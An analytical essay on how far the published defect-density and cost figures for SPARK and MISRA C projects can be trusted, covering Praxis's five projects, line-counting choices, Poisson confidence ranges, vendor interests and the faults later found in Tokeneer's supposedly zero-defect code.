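# How reliable are the published cost and defect figures for SPARK and MISRA C projects?

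## SPARK, MISRA C and the kinds of claim made for them

SPARK and MISRA C are language subsets, restricted forms of Ada and C respectively. They leave out some features of the full languages, which makes programs easier to read and check. Engineers use them for software whose failure could kill people or expose secrets, such as flight controls, car electronics and access control. Since the 1990s, firms that build such software and firms that sell tools for it have published figures on how many defects these subsets prevent and how much money they save.

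C programs often have no single fixed meaning, because the language's international standard deliberately leaves some results open. *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2018) gives the example of shifting the number 1, stored in 32 bits, left by 32 places. The result should be zero, but Intel's processors since the 286 use only the last five bits of the shift count. For a count of 32 those bits are all 0, so a compiler that translates the shift directly into the processor's own instruction leaves the 1 unchanged. Forcing every compiler to give zero would require an extra test on each shift, so the standard sets no requirement and the result is called undefined behaviour. A program containing such a shift can pass its tests on one machine and fail on another.

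C itself is unlikely to change much, because compiler makers and their customers depend on the speed and backward compatibility that this looseness allows. A new, cleaner language can be hard to adopt. Amey (2002), in *Correctness By Construction*, complained that you could neither buy a compiler for one elegant research language nor hire staff who knew it. With a subset, projects can keep their existing compilers, textbooks and programmers. According to Bagnara and colleagues, the main safety standards for industrial equipment, cars, railways and aircraft all now require or recommend a language subset.

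### Two ways to restrict a language

MISRA C came out of the British car industry. The MISRA project began in 1990 under a government programme, and its 1994 guidelines called for a restricted subset of a standardised language. Ford and Land Rover were each writing in-house rules for C at the time. MISRA wrote a common set, first published in 1998, and other industries adopted it. The rules ban or discourage constructs that often cause errors, such as an assignment (one equals sign) inside a condition, where the programmer probably meant a comparison (two equals signs). Sources differ on the number of guidelines in the 2025 edition. Perforce's *Achieve Uncompromising Safety and Reliability with MISRA®* gives 225, while AdaCore's *SPARK Doesn't Comply With MISRA C. It Makes Most of It Moot* (2026) uses a count of 18 directives and roughly 155 rules.

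Programmers check their code against the rules with static analysis tools, which examine source code without running it. For some rules, a tool can always determine whether the code complies. MISRA marks others "undecidable", because the answer depends on what happens when the program runs. Kanig (2021), in *A Comparison of SPARK with MISRA C and Frama-C*, counts 27 of these. When a tool cannot settle a case under such a rule, it must either report a possible violation, which will sometimes be a false alarm, or report nothing and sometimes miss a real one. Projects may also depart from many of the rules if they record and justify each deviation. MISRA (2020) leaves the acceptance criteria for compliance to negotiation between the buyer of the software and its supplier, so two "MISRA compliant" products may have met quite different requirements. MISRA also warns that adherence "does not in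 itself ensure error-free robust software".

SPARK's designers wanted to go beyond listing hazards and define a language in which the source code alone determines what a program will do, whichever compiler translates it. Full Ada, for example, lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression, which can affect the result if evaluating one part changes a variable that another part reads. SPARK bans expressions with such side effects, so every order gives the same answer. Amey adds two further aims, that a machine can check every rule of the language and that every SPARK program is also a legal Ada program. He writes that MISRA C neither is nor claims to be "a logically sound sublanguage". This is a competitor's judgement, but MISRA's own account of undecidable rules supports it.

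SPARK also adds mathematical proof to Ada. Programmers attach contracts to their code, stating what each piece needs before it runs and what it delivers afterwards, and the SPARK tools try to prove that the code meets them. In 2002 programmers wrote these contracts as special comments, and the language allowed neither recursion (a routine that calls itself) nor memory requested while the program runs. Contracts are now part of Ada's own syntax, and SPARK allows recursion and a restricted form of pointer. The best-known SPARK figures date from the earlier period, so they describe a smaller language and older tools than today's.

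### What a SPARK tool catches

Amey illustrates the benefit with a simplified fault from the avionics of a Lockheed transport aircraft. A function decides whether a bell should sound in the cockpit. It should ring for a warning or a caution and stay silent for an advisory message. With the names changed, the faulty version looks like this:

```ada
type Alert_Level is (Advisory, Caution, Warning);

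function Ring_Bell (Level : Alert_Level) return Boolean is
   Ring : Boolean;            -- no value yet
begin
   if Level = Warning then
      Ring := True;
   elsif Level = Advisory then
      Ring := False;
   end if;                    -- a caution matches neither test
   return Ring;
end Ring_Bell;
```

When a caution arrives, neither branch runs, and the function returns whatever was already in that spot of memory. Most leftover bytes are not zero, and compilers typically treat any nonzero value as True, so the bell usually rings, correctly. A tester can run the faulty path repeatedly and see nothing wrong. The SPARK Examiner, the checking tool of the time, checks every path through the function without running it and reports that the result may be undefined.

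A hurried programmer could silence the warning in this example by setting Ring to False on the first line. Every path would then return a defined value, but the bell would never ring for a caution. To catch that, somebody has to write the requirement as a contract (the bell rings exactly when the level is not Advisory) so that the tools can compare the code with it. If the requirement itself is wrong, the proof will still succeed for code that matches it.

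Not all the credit in this case belongs to SPARK. If the programmer had used Ada's case statement, an ordinary Ada compiler would have rejected the function for leaving out a level. MISRA C has a rule against reading a variable before it has a value, and another that a chain of else-if tests must end in a plain else, which this function breaks.

SPARK and MISRA C differ when an initialization fault spans several functions. AdaCore's *Initializing Data Before Use* gives the example of a C function that sets its result only when a flag is on, and a second function that calls it with the flag off and then reads the result. MISRA C forbids this, but the rule is undecidable, and most checkers miss some instances. SPARK makes the problem tractable with a stricter rule that each routine must give a value to all its outputs before it returns. The tool can then check each routine separately, and the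 results hold for the whole program. The drawback is that the programmer has to set an output even where no caller would read it.

### Four kinds of claim

Most of the published figures describe projects, whereas a report that a function may return an undefined value describes only that function. People who argue for SPARK or MISRA C switch between four quite different kinds of claim.

Some claims are about how few defects were found. They usually give the defect density, which is the number of known defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). Anthony Hall and colleagues at the British firm Praxis developed a method called correctness by construction. In a typical example of such a claim, the page *Correctness by Construction* on Hall's website promises fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 10,000 lines would have less than one known defect. Residual defects,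 those still in the code after the developer's own checks, are counted only once somebody finds them.

Other claims concern the effort of verification, which is all the reviewing, testing and proving a developer does to show that the software does what it should. Verification is a large part of the cost of critical software. Amey puts it at as much as 80 percent of development costs in some cases, citing a private communication from a productivity study at an aerospace company that he does not name.

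Claims of lower total cost are broader because they must also cover specification, training, tools and later repairs. A project can save on testing and still cost more overall if the effort shifts earlier, into writing a formal specification. Hall's page gives a productivity figure of up to around 30 lines of code a day alongside its defect figure. One would need to know what the same program would have cost by another method to calculate a saving from that figure.

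The same difficulties affect figures for defects, verification effort and total cost. A gain can only be measured against a baseline, the result expected without the method. A density of 0.1 defects per thousand lines is a tenfold improvement if the norm is 1, but no improvement if the norm is already 0.1. There may also be a selection effect. If firms write papers about the projects that went well, the average of the published figures will overstate the method's benefit even when every figure is correct. A confounder, another cause that varies along with the method, could also explain the result. The most obvious candidate is a skilled team. Correctness by construction also combines several practices. Hall's page lists requirements engineering, formal methods and a systematic approach to architecture alongside analysis with SPARK, so a low defect density under that method can't be credited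 to the language alone.

The remaining claim is that a program is free of a class of error. For example, a proof of absence of run-time errors shows that the code cannot fail through faults such as overflow or an out-of-range index. This claim concerns only the program, so it doesn't depend on a baseline, a sample of projects or the team's skill. Anyone with the code and the tool can rerun the proof.

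Proving that a program is free of a given kind of error requires a sound tool, one that finds every instance of that error. Kanig contrasts sound tools with "bug finders", which look for likely mistakes and may miss some, so a clean report from one doesn't guarantee there are none. Sound tools also exist for C. Kanig lists Polyspace and Frama-C, which can prove the absence of run-time errors, although C makes the analysis harder, mostly because of its unrestricted pointers.

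The proof also has limits that a sales summary can easily omit. It covers only the part of the system written in SPARK, and it assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully. Amey concedes that SPARK cannot change how compilers behave. Projects that use SPARK can also differ in how much they prove. AdaCore describes five levels. At Stone, the code merely stays inside the SPARK subset. Bronze adds proof that no variable is read before it has a value, and Silver adds proof that there are no run-time errors. Gold extends the proof to chosen properties, and Platinum to everything the program should do. Bronze is largely automatic, but Silver usually requires writing extra contracts by hand.

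A proof at Silver level does not imply a low defect density, because the program may still compute the wrong thing without crashing. A low defect density also does not show that any class of error is absent, so using either claim as evidence for the other requires further argument.

### Who publishes the figures

Most of the numbers for SPARK come from Praxis. The firm developed the language and its tools and also built critical software for clients, so good results helped both businesses. Amey was a principal consultant there and a principal author of the SPARK Examiner, and in his article he tells readers where to get the language definition. After changes of ownership, Praxis became Altran Praxis and then Altran.

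AdaCore, which sells Ada compilers, partnered with Praxis on SPARK. In AdaCore's announcement, Praxis's managing director spoke of "significant technical and market opportunities for SPARK". When the two firms launched a joint toolset, SPARK Pro, in 2009, AdaCore's publicity mentioned Tokeneer, an access-control system that Praxis had built for the US National Security Agency (NSA) and that became famous for a claim of zero defects. So a figure from a research contract was helping to sell a product within a few years. AdaCore merged with CodeSecure in 2025 and now offers CodeSecure's C and C++ checker, CodeSonar, alongside its SPARK tools. In 2021 Kanig, writing for AdaCore, had put CodeSonar among the bug finders that can give no guarantees.

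Sellers of rule checkers have the most to gain from MISRA C. Their position is strong because MISRA itself says that any realistic process for checking code against its guidelines will involve at least one such tool. MISRA (2025) describes itself as a collaboration of manufacturers, component suppliers, engineering consultancies and academics, and does not list tool sellers. However, the 2020 compliance document thanks two people for a significant part in writing it, one of whom worked for LDRA, a seller of checkers, and the other formerly for Programming Research, another seller. Bagnara and colleagues, all three of whom belong to BUGSENG, also work for a seller of checkers. People with these commercial ties probably know the rules better than anyone, and the ties do not make their explanations wrong, but few people with a stake in MISRA C would profit from publishing a disappointing result.

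Lockheed used SPARK in the C-130J transport aircraft, which it developed at its own risk, but did not sell the language. It claimed better code at lower cost, and it had certifiers and air forces to satisfy. Much of what Amey reports about the aircraft comes from Lockheed's own papers and a conference workshop.

The NSA comes closest to a customer without a product to promote, but it had its own reasons for wanting the project. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006) explain in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* that the agency commissioned the work as a demonstration, to see how Praxis's method matched a demanding level of security certification and to measure defects and productivity under controlled conditions. The parties agreed to measure before they knew the outcome, which makes the figures more credible, but the agency hoped for a particular answer. AdaCore's *Tokeneer*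 describes the later public release of the material as an effort to prove that rigorous development can be cost-effective. A separate company, SPRE, tested the software, but it had also built the simulated devices that the software ran against, and its Bill Everett signed the 2006 paper with staff from Praxis and the NSA.

The UK Ministry of Defence had an outside company, Aerosystems International, examine the C-130J's software after civil certification was complete. The study was unusual because it covered code from several subcontractors in several languages, so it could compare SPARK with other code on the same aircraft. Amey reports its conclusions on defects as ratios, without the defect counts or the amounts of code behind them.

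## How defects per thousand lines are counted

A defect density is a fraction, and the number on top, the known defects, depends partly on the code and partly on how hard anyone has looked:

found defects = residual defects × chance of finding each one

Suppose a developer delivers a 50,000-line program that still contains 20 defects. If many people use every part of it for years, they might find 18 of them, or 0.36 per thousand lines (KLOC). If one office uses a few of its functions for a few months, it might find 2, or 0.04 per KLOC. The buyer cares about all 20, but nobody can count them directly.

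Jones (2017) wrote in *Bursting the formal methods bubble*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that one possible reason for Tokeneer's small number of known bugs is that very few people had used the software in earnest.

### Praxis's five projects

The figures Praxis published for its own projects cover 1992 to 2003. *Recent results with Correctness by Construction and SPARK* (Chapman, 2005) gives the year, size and defect density of five projects, but not how long each system was observed or what share of it was in SPARK. The last two columns below fill in those details from other accounts where possible.

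| Project | Year | Lines | Defects per KLOC | Code in SPARK | Observation and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS (air-traffic information) | 1992 | 197,000 | 0.75 | Almost certainly none | First 16 months after delivery; live from 1993 |
| SHOLIS (helicopter limits for ships) | 1997 | 27,000 | 0.22 | Nearly all | Period not stated; still awaiting evaluation in 2000 |
| MULTOS CA (smart-card certificates) | 1999 | 100,000 | 0.04 | About 30% | One-year warranty; built for non-stop service |
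| SAWCS | 2001 | 39,000 | 0.05 | Probably most | Not stated |
| Tokeneer (access control) | 2003 | 10,000 | 0 | Practically all the lines counted | A simulated year of activity |

CDIS served air-traffic controllers in London. Praxis specified it in a formal notation but, according to *Redevelopment of an Industrial Case Study Using Event B and Rodin*, applied no formal reasoning to the specification. Praxis acquired SPARK only in 1994, when it took over Program Validation Limited, the firm that first developed the language. So CDIS, the first system in the series Chapman presented under the heading of correctness by construction and SPARK, very probably contained no SPARK.

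SHOLIS tells a ship's crew whether conditions are safe for a helicopter to take off or land. In *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000), King, Hammond and colleagues describe its code as SPARK, except for some assembler that starts the machine and some ordinary Ada that communicates with the hardware. At the time, the Royal Navy was to adopt the system only if a later evaluation went well. Any defects known by then had been found in testing and trials, not over years of use at sea.

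Little is known about how much anyone used SAWCS. The share of its code written in SPARK is a guess based on the number of verification conditions on Chapman's slides. These are the small mathematical statements that must hold for the code to be correct. The SPARK tools had generated 18,655 of them for SAWCS, or about 480 per thousand lines. SHOLIS produced about 330 per thousand lines with nearly all its code in SPARK, so most of SAWCS was probably in SPARK too.

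Tokeneer's use before Praxis published the zero came from SPRE, the outside tester, which simulated a year's activity.

The chance of finding a defect must therefore have varied a great deal between the five projects, and it probably fell from the first to the last. Controllers worked with CDIS every day, while Tokeneer had a simulator.

### What counts as a defect, and from when

Engineers distinguish a fault, a mistake in the code or the specification, from a failure, the wrong behaviour the fault causes when it takes effect. Many faults never cause a failure. On its page *The Toolset*, the maker of one code-analysis product counts only a "fault that failed" and reports 0.26 per thousand lines since the first release in 1999, which it calls about three times better than CDIS. But the 0.75 for CDIS covers measured defects of all kinds, so some of the gap may come from the definition. In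 course notes on an outside study of CDIS, Tian (2014) lists the difference between faults and failures as a consistency problem in that study's data.

Comparing two defect densities also requires knowing which kinds of defect were counted. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* asked for three counts to be kept separate: functional defects that affect safety, all functional defects, and all defects, including spelling mistakes. *Industrial case study* (Croxford, 2006) reports two minor failures for Tokeneer, both in the user documentation, and no major or critical ones, and summarises this as "zero defects". Counting those two failures against Tokeneer's 9,939 lines would give 0.2 defects per KLOC instead of zero, nearly the SHOLIS figure.

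Leaving out documentation errors is defensible, and Praxis did the same on SHOLIS. The team counted an error in the specification, design or code if it could have led to a fault in the delivered system, and left out simple documentation errors and incorrect test scripts. That rule still gives a trivial fault the same weight as a dangerous one. King and colleagues could not analyse severity. They considered using repair effort as a measure, but noted that writing "and" for "or" in a specification takes seconds to correct and can completely change its meaning.

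The starting date of the count matters at least as much. The SHOLIS team recorded 330 faults during development, or about 12 per KLOC. These don't reflect badly on Praxis, since checking is meant to find faults before delivery. But the published figure of 0.22 per KLOC corresponds to six defects, and when a count is this small, moving the starting date by one phase of testing can double it.

The published count for the MULTOS CA smart-card project is four defects after delivery. *Realising the Benefits of Formal Methods* (Hall, 2007) charts the phases in which the project's errors were introduced and removed. The customer's own tests found four specification errors, and one survived into operation. If those tests came before delivery, as the order of the phases suggests, a count starting with them would be at least eight.

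The search method also limits which defects can be found. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, ran a bug-finding tool over 120,499 lines of C from a mature, widely used industrial control system. Engineers had reverse-engineered the code from assembly language into C. After analysts reviewed each report, eight significant findings remained, or 0.07 per KLOC, a third of the SHOLIS figure. However, the analysts had set the tool to look for only eight kinds of defect, such as division by zero. It could not find any other kind, including cases where the code did the wrong thing without containing one of those eight defects.

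### Which lines count

SHOLIS has 133,000 lines in total, but Praxis divided by 27,000. King and colleagues break the total down into 13,000 lines of declarations, 14,000 of executable statements, 54,000 of data-flow contracts, 20,000 of proof contracts, and 32,000 that are blank or hold ordinary comments. The same six defects come to 0.43 per KLOC if only statements are counted, 0.22 with declarations added, 0.06 with contracts as well, and 0.05 over every line.

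Praxis chose one of the stricter options, which also fits the usual definition. Colorado State University (2025), for example, teaches defect density as defects per 1,000 source lines that are not comments. But SPARK contracts, which were comments in 1997, now count as code. Under the same definition, the same program in today's SPARK could have up to four times as many lines, and so a reported density as little as a quarter the size. The real change would be smaller, because the SHOLIS team spread its flow contracts over many lines to make them easier to maintain. Still, a modern figure and one from the 1990s can differ severalfold for the same number of defects.

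For Tokeneer, Praxis again left the contracts out of the line count. *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) gives 9,939 lines of core code, about 8,000 further lines of contracts, and 3,697 lines of supporting software in ordinary Ada. The reported figure of zero defects covers only the core. That is reasonable for judging what the method achieves, since Praxis did not apply its full method to the supporting code, but defects in either part would affect a user.

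Generated and repeated code can also distort the fraction. If a tool writes 20,000 lines from a small table with one wrong entry, the team will probably record one defect, however many lines are wrong. Copying a routine instead of calling it adds lines without adding much that can go wrong independently. Chapman's table has a single size column and no note on generated or repeated code.

One of the five projects has two published densities. Chapman gives 0.05 defects per thousand lines for the 2001 project, while Hall gives 0.087 for that year in a chart of the same series. Two defects in 39,000 lines make 0.05. That line count can't produce 0.087, because three defects would give 0.077 and four 0.103, but two defects in 23,000 lines would fit. Unless one of the figures is a mistake, Chapman and Hall probably divided by different line counts.

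### MULTOS CA: four defects in 100,000 lines

MULTOS is an operating system for smart cards that lets several applications share one card. Its certification authority (CA) issues digital certificates, which are signed data that make cards and applications hard to forge. Praxis built the system that produces these certificates. The machines that sign certificates and generate secret keys sit in a tamper-proof room, and an ordinary PC outside handles the screens and does nothing critical to security. The customer wanted the system to run continuously for six months, and upgrading or restarting it took operators considerable effort.

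Chapman (2002) reported in *Ada success story in IEEE Software*, a post to a newsgroup for Ada programmers, that the final system had 0.04 defects per KLOC after delivery, or four defects in 100,000 lines. He wrote that "a significant proportion" of the system was in Ada 95 and SPARK 95, and that using Ada contributed significantly to its success.

*Industrial Experience with SPARK*, an earlier paper by Chapman, describes the software as roughly 30 percent SPARK, 30 percent ordinary Ada, 30 percent C++, 5 percent C and 5 percent SQL. The SPARK part was the security kernel, which enforces the security rules inside the tamper-proof room. Ordinary Ada handled communication between programs and access to the database, and C++ drew the screens. Praxis judged that writing the whole system in SPARK would be impractical. So about 70,000 of the 100,000 lines behind this well-known SPARK figure are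 not SPARK.

It would help to know where the four defects were. At least one came from the specification, according to Hall, and no programming language would have prevented it. The SPARK code's defect density would be 0.13 per KLOC if all four affected it and 0 if none did. Even zero would be weak evidence for SPARK. If the language made no difference and defects fell on lines at random, each of the four would fall outside the SPARK code with probability 0.7, and all four would do so with probability 0.7⁴, or about one time in four.

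The low figure for the whole system could just as well reflect factors common to all the languages. Praxis wrote a formal specification and also restricted the ordinary Ada, for example by fixing the number of parallel tasks and forbidding memory allocation while the program runs.

Praxis gave a one-year warranty, which Croxford lists beside the figure of 0.04 defects per thousand lines without stating whether the count stopped when the warranty ended. A warranty makes the count more complete because the customer has a reason to report faults. A year of non-stop service is also far more use than Tokeneer had. But the system's one customer issued certificates in much the same way each day. The operators would notice a crash or a wrong certificate, but a weakness that only a forger would exploit could go undetected for years because ordinary use wouldn't reveal it.

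### How much a count of four can show

Small counts vary a lot by luck. If Praxis could have built the same system many times over by the same method, it would sometimes have ended up with two known defects and sometimes with seven. Statisticians usually model this with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

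P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

For MULTOS CA, k is 4, and the usual 95 percent range for λ is 1.09 to 10.24. At the lower limit, four or more defects would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and at the upper limit, four or fewer would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing by 100 KLOC gives a range of about 0.01 to 0.10 defects per KLOC. The data are therefore consistent with a true defect rate anywhere from about a quarter of the headline figure to two and a half times that figure.

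If a program is expected to have λ known defects, the Poisson probability that it has none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5 percent when λ is about 3. For Tokeneer's 9.939 KLOC, that is a rate of 0.30 per KLOC. Tokeneer's count of zero therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, a rate of known defects much above 0.3 per KLOC, but it does not rule out SHOLIS's rate of 0.22. At that rate, a program of Tokeneer's size would have 2.2 known defects on average, and about one such program in nine would have none.

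That calculation also assumes that people find every defect. If they find only a third, the upper bound on residual defects triples to about 0.9 per KLOC, which is higher than the published figure for CDIS. Allowing for missed defects seems realistic, because Barnes reports that closer review and improved tools found five defects in Tokeneer's core, or 0.5 per KLOC, after the code's release in 2008.

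The ranges below use the same arithmetic for all five projects. Chapman published defect densities and code sizes, so the defect counts for CDIS, SHOLIS and SAWCS are the product of the two.

| Project | Defects found | Defects per KLOC | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDIS | about 148 | 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| SHOLIS | 6 | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| MULTOS CA | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| SAWCS | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
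| Tokeneer | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.30 |

These ranges are, if anything, too narrow. Defects often come in clusters, because one misunderstanding can produce several, and clustering makes counts vary more than the Poisson formula assumes. The ranges also cover only chance variation in the count, and leave out differences in defect definitions, line counting and software use.

The last three projects in Hall's chart of progress do not support the claim that Praxis was "continuing to drive down defect rates" as it refined the process. Together they had six defects in about 149,000 lines, or 0.04 per KLOC. At that rate, a program as small as Tokeneer would show no defects two times out of three. The counts do not show a difference between the 1999 and 2003 defect rates, and Hall's chart shows a higher rate for the 2001 project than for the one before it.

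The evidence for a drop from SHOLIS to MULTOS CA is stronger. If both systems had the same underlying rate, a split of the ten defects at least this lopsided towards the smaller system would occur about one time in a hundred. But this comparison assumes that Praxis counted lines the same way for both. If it had included contracts for SHOLIS, the 0.22 would have been 0.06 and the difference would have vanished. SHOLIS, which had the higher rate, was also nearly all SPARK, while MULTOS CA was mostly not SPARK.

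The gap in residual defect density between CDIS and the later projects is too large for chance, but it could partly reflect a lower chance of finding defects in the later systems. If the controllers found 90 percent of the defects in CDIS, its residual density was 0.83 per thousand lines. For MULTOS CA to have had the same density, its operators would have had to find only about 5 percent of its defects during round-the-clock service. That seems too low, so some of the fall in density is probably real. For SHOLIS the figure would be 26 percent, which is quite possible for a system still waiting for its evaluation.

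Chapman ended his 2005 talk by urging buyers of critical software to demand fewer than 0.1 defects per KLOC, with a warranty. In a 10,000-line program, a single defect would breach that warranty. A supplier whose true rate was 0.22 would still deliver such a program with no defects, and so pass, about one time in nine. A supplier with no known defects would need about 30,000 lines to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below 0.1. Of the five projects, only MULTOS CA meets that 95 percent standard, and only narrowly, because a system of its size with a true rate of 0.1 would show four or fewer defects about 3 percent of the time.

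## Tokeneer and the claim of zero defects

Tokeneer is the smallest of Praxis's five projects and the only one with a published defect count of zero. The NSA built the original system to study biometrics, the use of physical traits such as fingerprints to identify people. It guarded an enclave, a locked room of workstations that held secret information. To get in, a user put a smart card into a reader outside the door and a finger on a scanner. If the certificates on the card were valid and the fingerprint matched, the system unlocked the door and wrote an authorisation onto the card that recorded the user's hours, clearance and role for that visit. The user then needed the same card to use the computers inside.

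### The part that Praxis rebuilt

The NSA's demonstration concerned the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of computer products. The standard has seven levels of assurance, EAL1 to EAL7, and much of the industry thought the upper ones were too difficult and expensive to attempt. The agency asked Praxis for EAL5, plus evidence for EAL6 and EAL7 if Praxis could produce it within the budget.

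Praxis rebuilt one component, the ID Station, which checks cards and fingerprints and controls the door. According to Barnes and colleagues, the team set the project's scope on the first day. The security-critical core was to be in SPARK, with support software in ordinary Ada to connect it to its devices. Everything else was out of scope, including the exit from the enclave, which the original system's specification had covered.

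The project used simulators instead of a real door, scanner and alarm. SPRE, the outside tester, wrote them in Albuquerque, and the core in England exchanged messages with them over the internet. Using the result on a real door would have required replacing the simulators, and probably some of the support software as well.

Praxis specified the station in about 100 pages of Z, a notation based on set theory and logic, with an English commentary. A separate document set out six security properties, including that the station unlocks the door only for a user with a valid card or when a guard commands it. Praxis argued by hand that the specification had these properties. It refined the specification into a more detailed design, wrote the code from that design and checked the code with the SPARK tools.

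The NSA's reviewers read the specification and the design. They saw no need to review the SPARK code in detail, because its organisation followed the design closely. They also skipped some of the evaluation that the Common Criteria require at the highest levels, because the budget was limited. The project itself judged that the work met EAL5 and in places exceeded it.

### A simulated year in two weeks

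SPRE tested the station by imitating its expected use. It defined eight modes of operation: a normal day, installation and upgrade, configuration changes, removal, backup and restore, power failure and recovery, review of the audit file, and "outlier" scenarios. The outliers are rare situations in which a failure could be critical, such as wrongly admitting someone while the clocks change from summer time. For each mode, SPRE listed the operations and how often they occur. Automated tests ran the operations at those frequencies, covering a year of activity in a couple of weeks.

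SPRE graded each failure as critical, major or minor and plotted the failures on a reliability demonstration chart. The horizontal axis shows running time, in units chosen so that a system exactly on target would fail once per unit on average. The vertical axis shows the failures so far. Two sloping lines divide the chart into regions for accepting the system, rejecting it and continuing the test, and the test ends when the plotted line leaves the middle region. SPRE allowed a 10 percent risk of rejecting a good system, a 10 percent risk of accepting a bad one, and a factor of 2 between the failure rates that count as good and bad. With these settings, the usual formula accepts a system that has failed n times once the running time T satisfies

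T ≥ ln 9 + n ln 2 ≈ 2.2 + 0.69n

A system with no failures passes after 2.2 units, and a system with two failures passes after about 3.6.

The test recorded no critical or major failures, and the line for minor failures reached the acceptance region. Barnes and colleagues concluded with 90 percent confidence that the station's reliability exceeded .9999. Reliability is the probability that a system runs without failure for a given amount of use, so .9999 means about one failure in 10,000 units of use. They do not name the unit. It can hardly be an hour, because a year has only 8,760 hours, less than the 10,000 that make up one unit on the chart. If the unit is a single operation, such as one attempt to enter, acceptance with two failures would require about 36,000 operations, or roughly 100 per simulated day, which seems plausible.

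The confidence level is also less clear than it looks. Barnes and colleagues say the test compares the target with a failure rate twice as strict. The usual version of the chart compares it with a failure rate twice as high, and the 10 percent risk is the chance of accepting a system that fails that often. On that version, SPRE's result would protect the buyer, with 90 percent confidence, against a system with a reliability of only .9998. The difference hardly matters for a door, but anyone reusing the figure would need to know which version applies.

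SPRE's result measures how often the station failed under the use that SPRE expected, and neither number counts defects. A program with a hundred defects could still have a reliability of about .9999 if each took effect once in a million operations, while a single defect on the path that every user takes could reduce reliability to zero. The chart would also have accepted a system that failed five times, provided it ran for about 5.7 units. Barnes and colleagues limit their conclusion to "the operational scenarios defined".

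### What the zero left out

In their 2004 slides, *Security by Construction*, Cooper, Widmaier and colleagues reported "Zero code defects found" and added the two user-manual defects in brackets. Two years later, Barnes and colleagues gave the number of defects found "in the system" as zero and moved the manual defects to a footnote. Their closing list of key statistics gives zero defects per thousand lines after delivery, with no footnote. The 2004 wording was more accurate, since a manual is part of a delivered system but not of its code.

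Both failures concerned aspects of the station that the manual did not mention. SPRE also saw other failures, which the project ruled out of scope. A review board checked how each failure was classified, but the paper doesn't give the number of out-of-scope failures or describe what went wrong. Some probably came from the support software or the simulators, and excluding those is fair to Praxis's method. However, the figure of zero defects then applies only to the core.

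At least one problem that SPRE found remained in the released software. When the station cannot read a new configuration file, it installs a default one. SPRE noticed this behaviour and closed the case as solved, but later testers saw it again.

The phrase "since delivery" also suggests more use than the station probably got. LRI's *Digiteo Seminar, Jim Woodcock, The Token Experiment* (2009), a French laboratory's notice of a talk, says the system went live in 2003. Martyn Thomas, replying to Jones on the system safety mailing list, called Tokeneer an NSA experiment that was never meant for operation. Thomas had reason to know because, as Jones had just reminded him, his own company did the work. The simulated devices also make his account more likely than LRI's. If he is right, the two years or so between delivery and the 2006 paper added little to what SPRE had already seen.

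Barnes and colleagues wrote that "we can never be sure" the core was free of defects, because certainty would take exhaustive testing, which is impractical.

### Defects in the core

The NSA and Praxis published the code, specifications and proofs in October 2008, a date given in the lecture slides *The Tokeneer Project*. The count of known defects then rose as people looked. The LRI notice of May 2009 has two, AdaCore's project page now has four, as does *Usability of AutoProof* (2016), and Barnes's total for the core, in 2011, was five. These are the five:

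| Fault | How it came to light | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The code multiplies a number before checking its range | Rerun of the proof tools, August 2008 | A bad configuration file can crash the station |
| An "and" stands where an "or" belongs | Spinellis read the code, October 2008 | The station can miss or forget a fault in its audit log |
| A test reads the wrong variable | CodePeer, a static analysis tool, August 2009 | An error branch never runs; security effect unknown |
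| A function ignores its own parameter | Warnings from a newer Ada compiler | None in the present program |
| One branch can never run | CodePeer, September 2009 | None |

The first fault came to light while the code was being prepared for release. The station reads a duration in seconds from a file, which should lie between 0 and 200, and converts it to tenths of a second. In simplified form, the code did this:

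```ada
Tenths := Raw_Duration * 10;        -- may overflow
if Tenths in 0 .. 2_000 then        -- the check comes too late
```

If the file contains a billion, the multiplication gives ten billion, which is too large for a 32-bit integer, and the program stops, possibly with the enclave door open. Checking that the raw value lies between 0 and 200 before multiplying removes the fault.

A proof of absence of run-time errors should have caught this, but the SPARK tools of 2003 could not resolve many overflow checks, so the team turned those checks off. By 2008 the tools had improved, and exactly one of the conditions they generated remained unproved. Testing had not found the fault either. SPRE's tests included configuration changes, but tests that imitate normal use would be unlikely to set a delay of a billion seconds.

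Spinellis (2008), in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code*, read one of the larger source files and found the second fault in less than an hour. The station keeps a flag that should become true when something goes wrong with the audit log and then stay true. Eight other places in the code either set the flag to true or combined its old value with the new result using "or", but the code that ran after deleting a log file used "and". As a result, a successful deletion erased the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion went unrecorded if there had been no earlier fault. Spinellis put a question mark after "logic error", but Woodcock's group later counted it as a defect.

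SPARK's flow analysis could not have found the mistake, because it checks which variables a result depends on, and the flag depends on the same variables with either word. The rule that the flag is true exactly when a critical fault has occurred was written in English, in a comment and in the design document. A tool could have found the mistake only if someone had written the rule as a contract.

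The third fault was probably a copying error. After checking that one operation had succeeded, the code should have checked the result of a second operation, but it checked the first result again. That check always passed, so the branch for handling a failure of the second operation could never run. The procedure also had no contract saying what it should deliver, so the tools had nothing to prove about it. This discovery led to a new SPARK tool, ZombieScope, that looks for code that can never run.

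This fault is hard to reconcile with the testing that Barnes and colleagues describe. They write that Praxis added tests until the tests exercised every statement and branch, but no test can exercise a branch that cannot run. Either coverage fell short of 100 percent here, or someone excused the branch as unreachable without working out why it could not run.

The fourth fault was in a function that the team hid from the SPARK analyser because it used a feature that SPARK did not allow. The 2006 paper nevertheless describes the core as "pure SPARK". The function reads an outside variable when it should read the value passed to it. The program calls it only once, and on that call the two are the same, so the result is correct. The fifth item, a branch for a card state that the support software never reports, is hardly a defect. Dropping it gives a count of four, which may be how AdaCore arrived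 at its figure.

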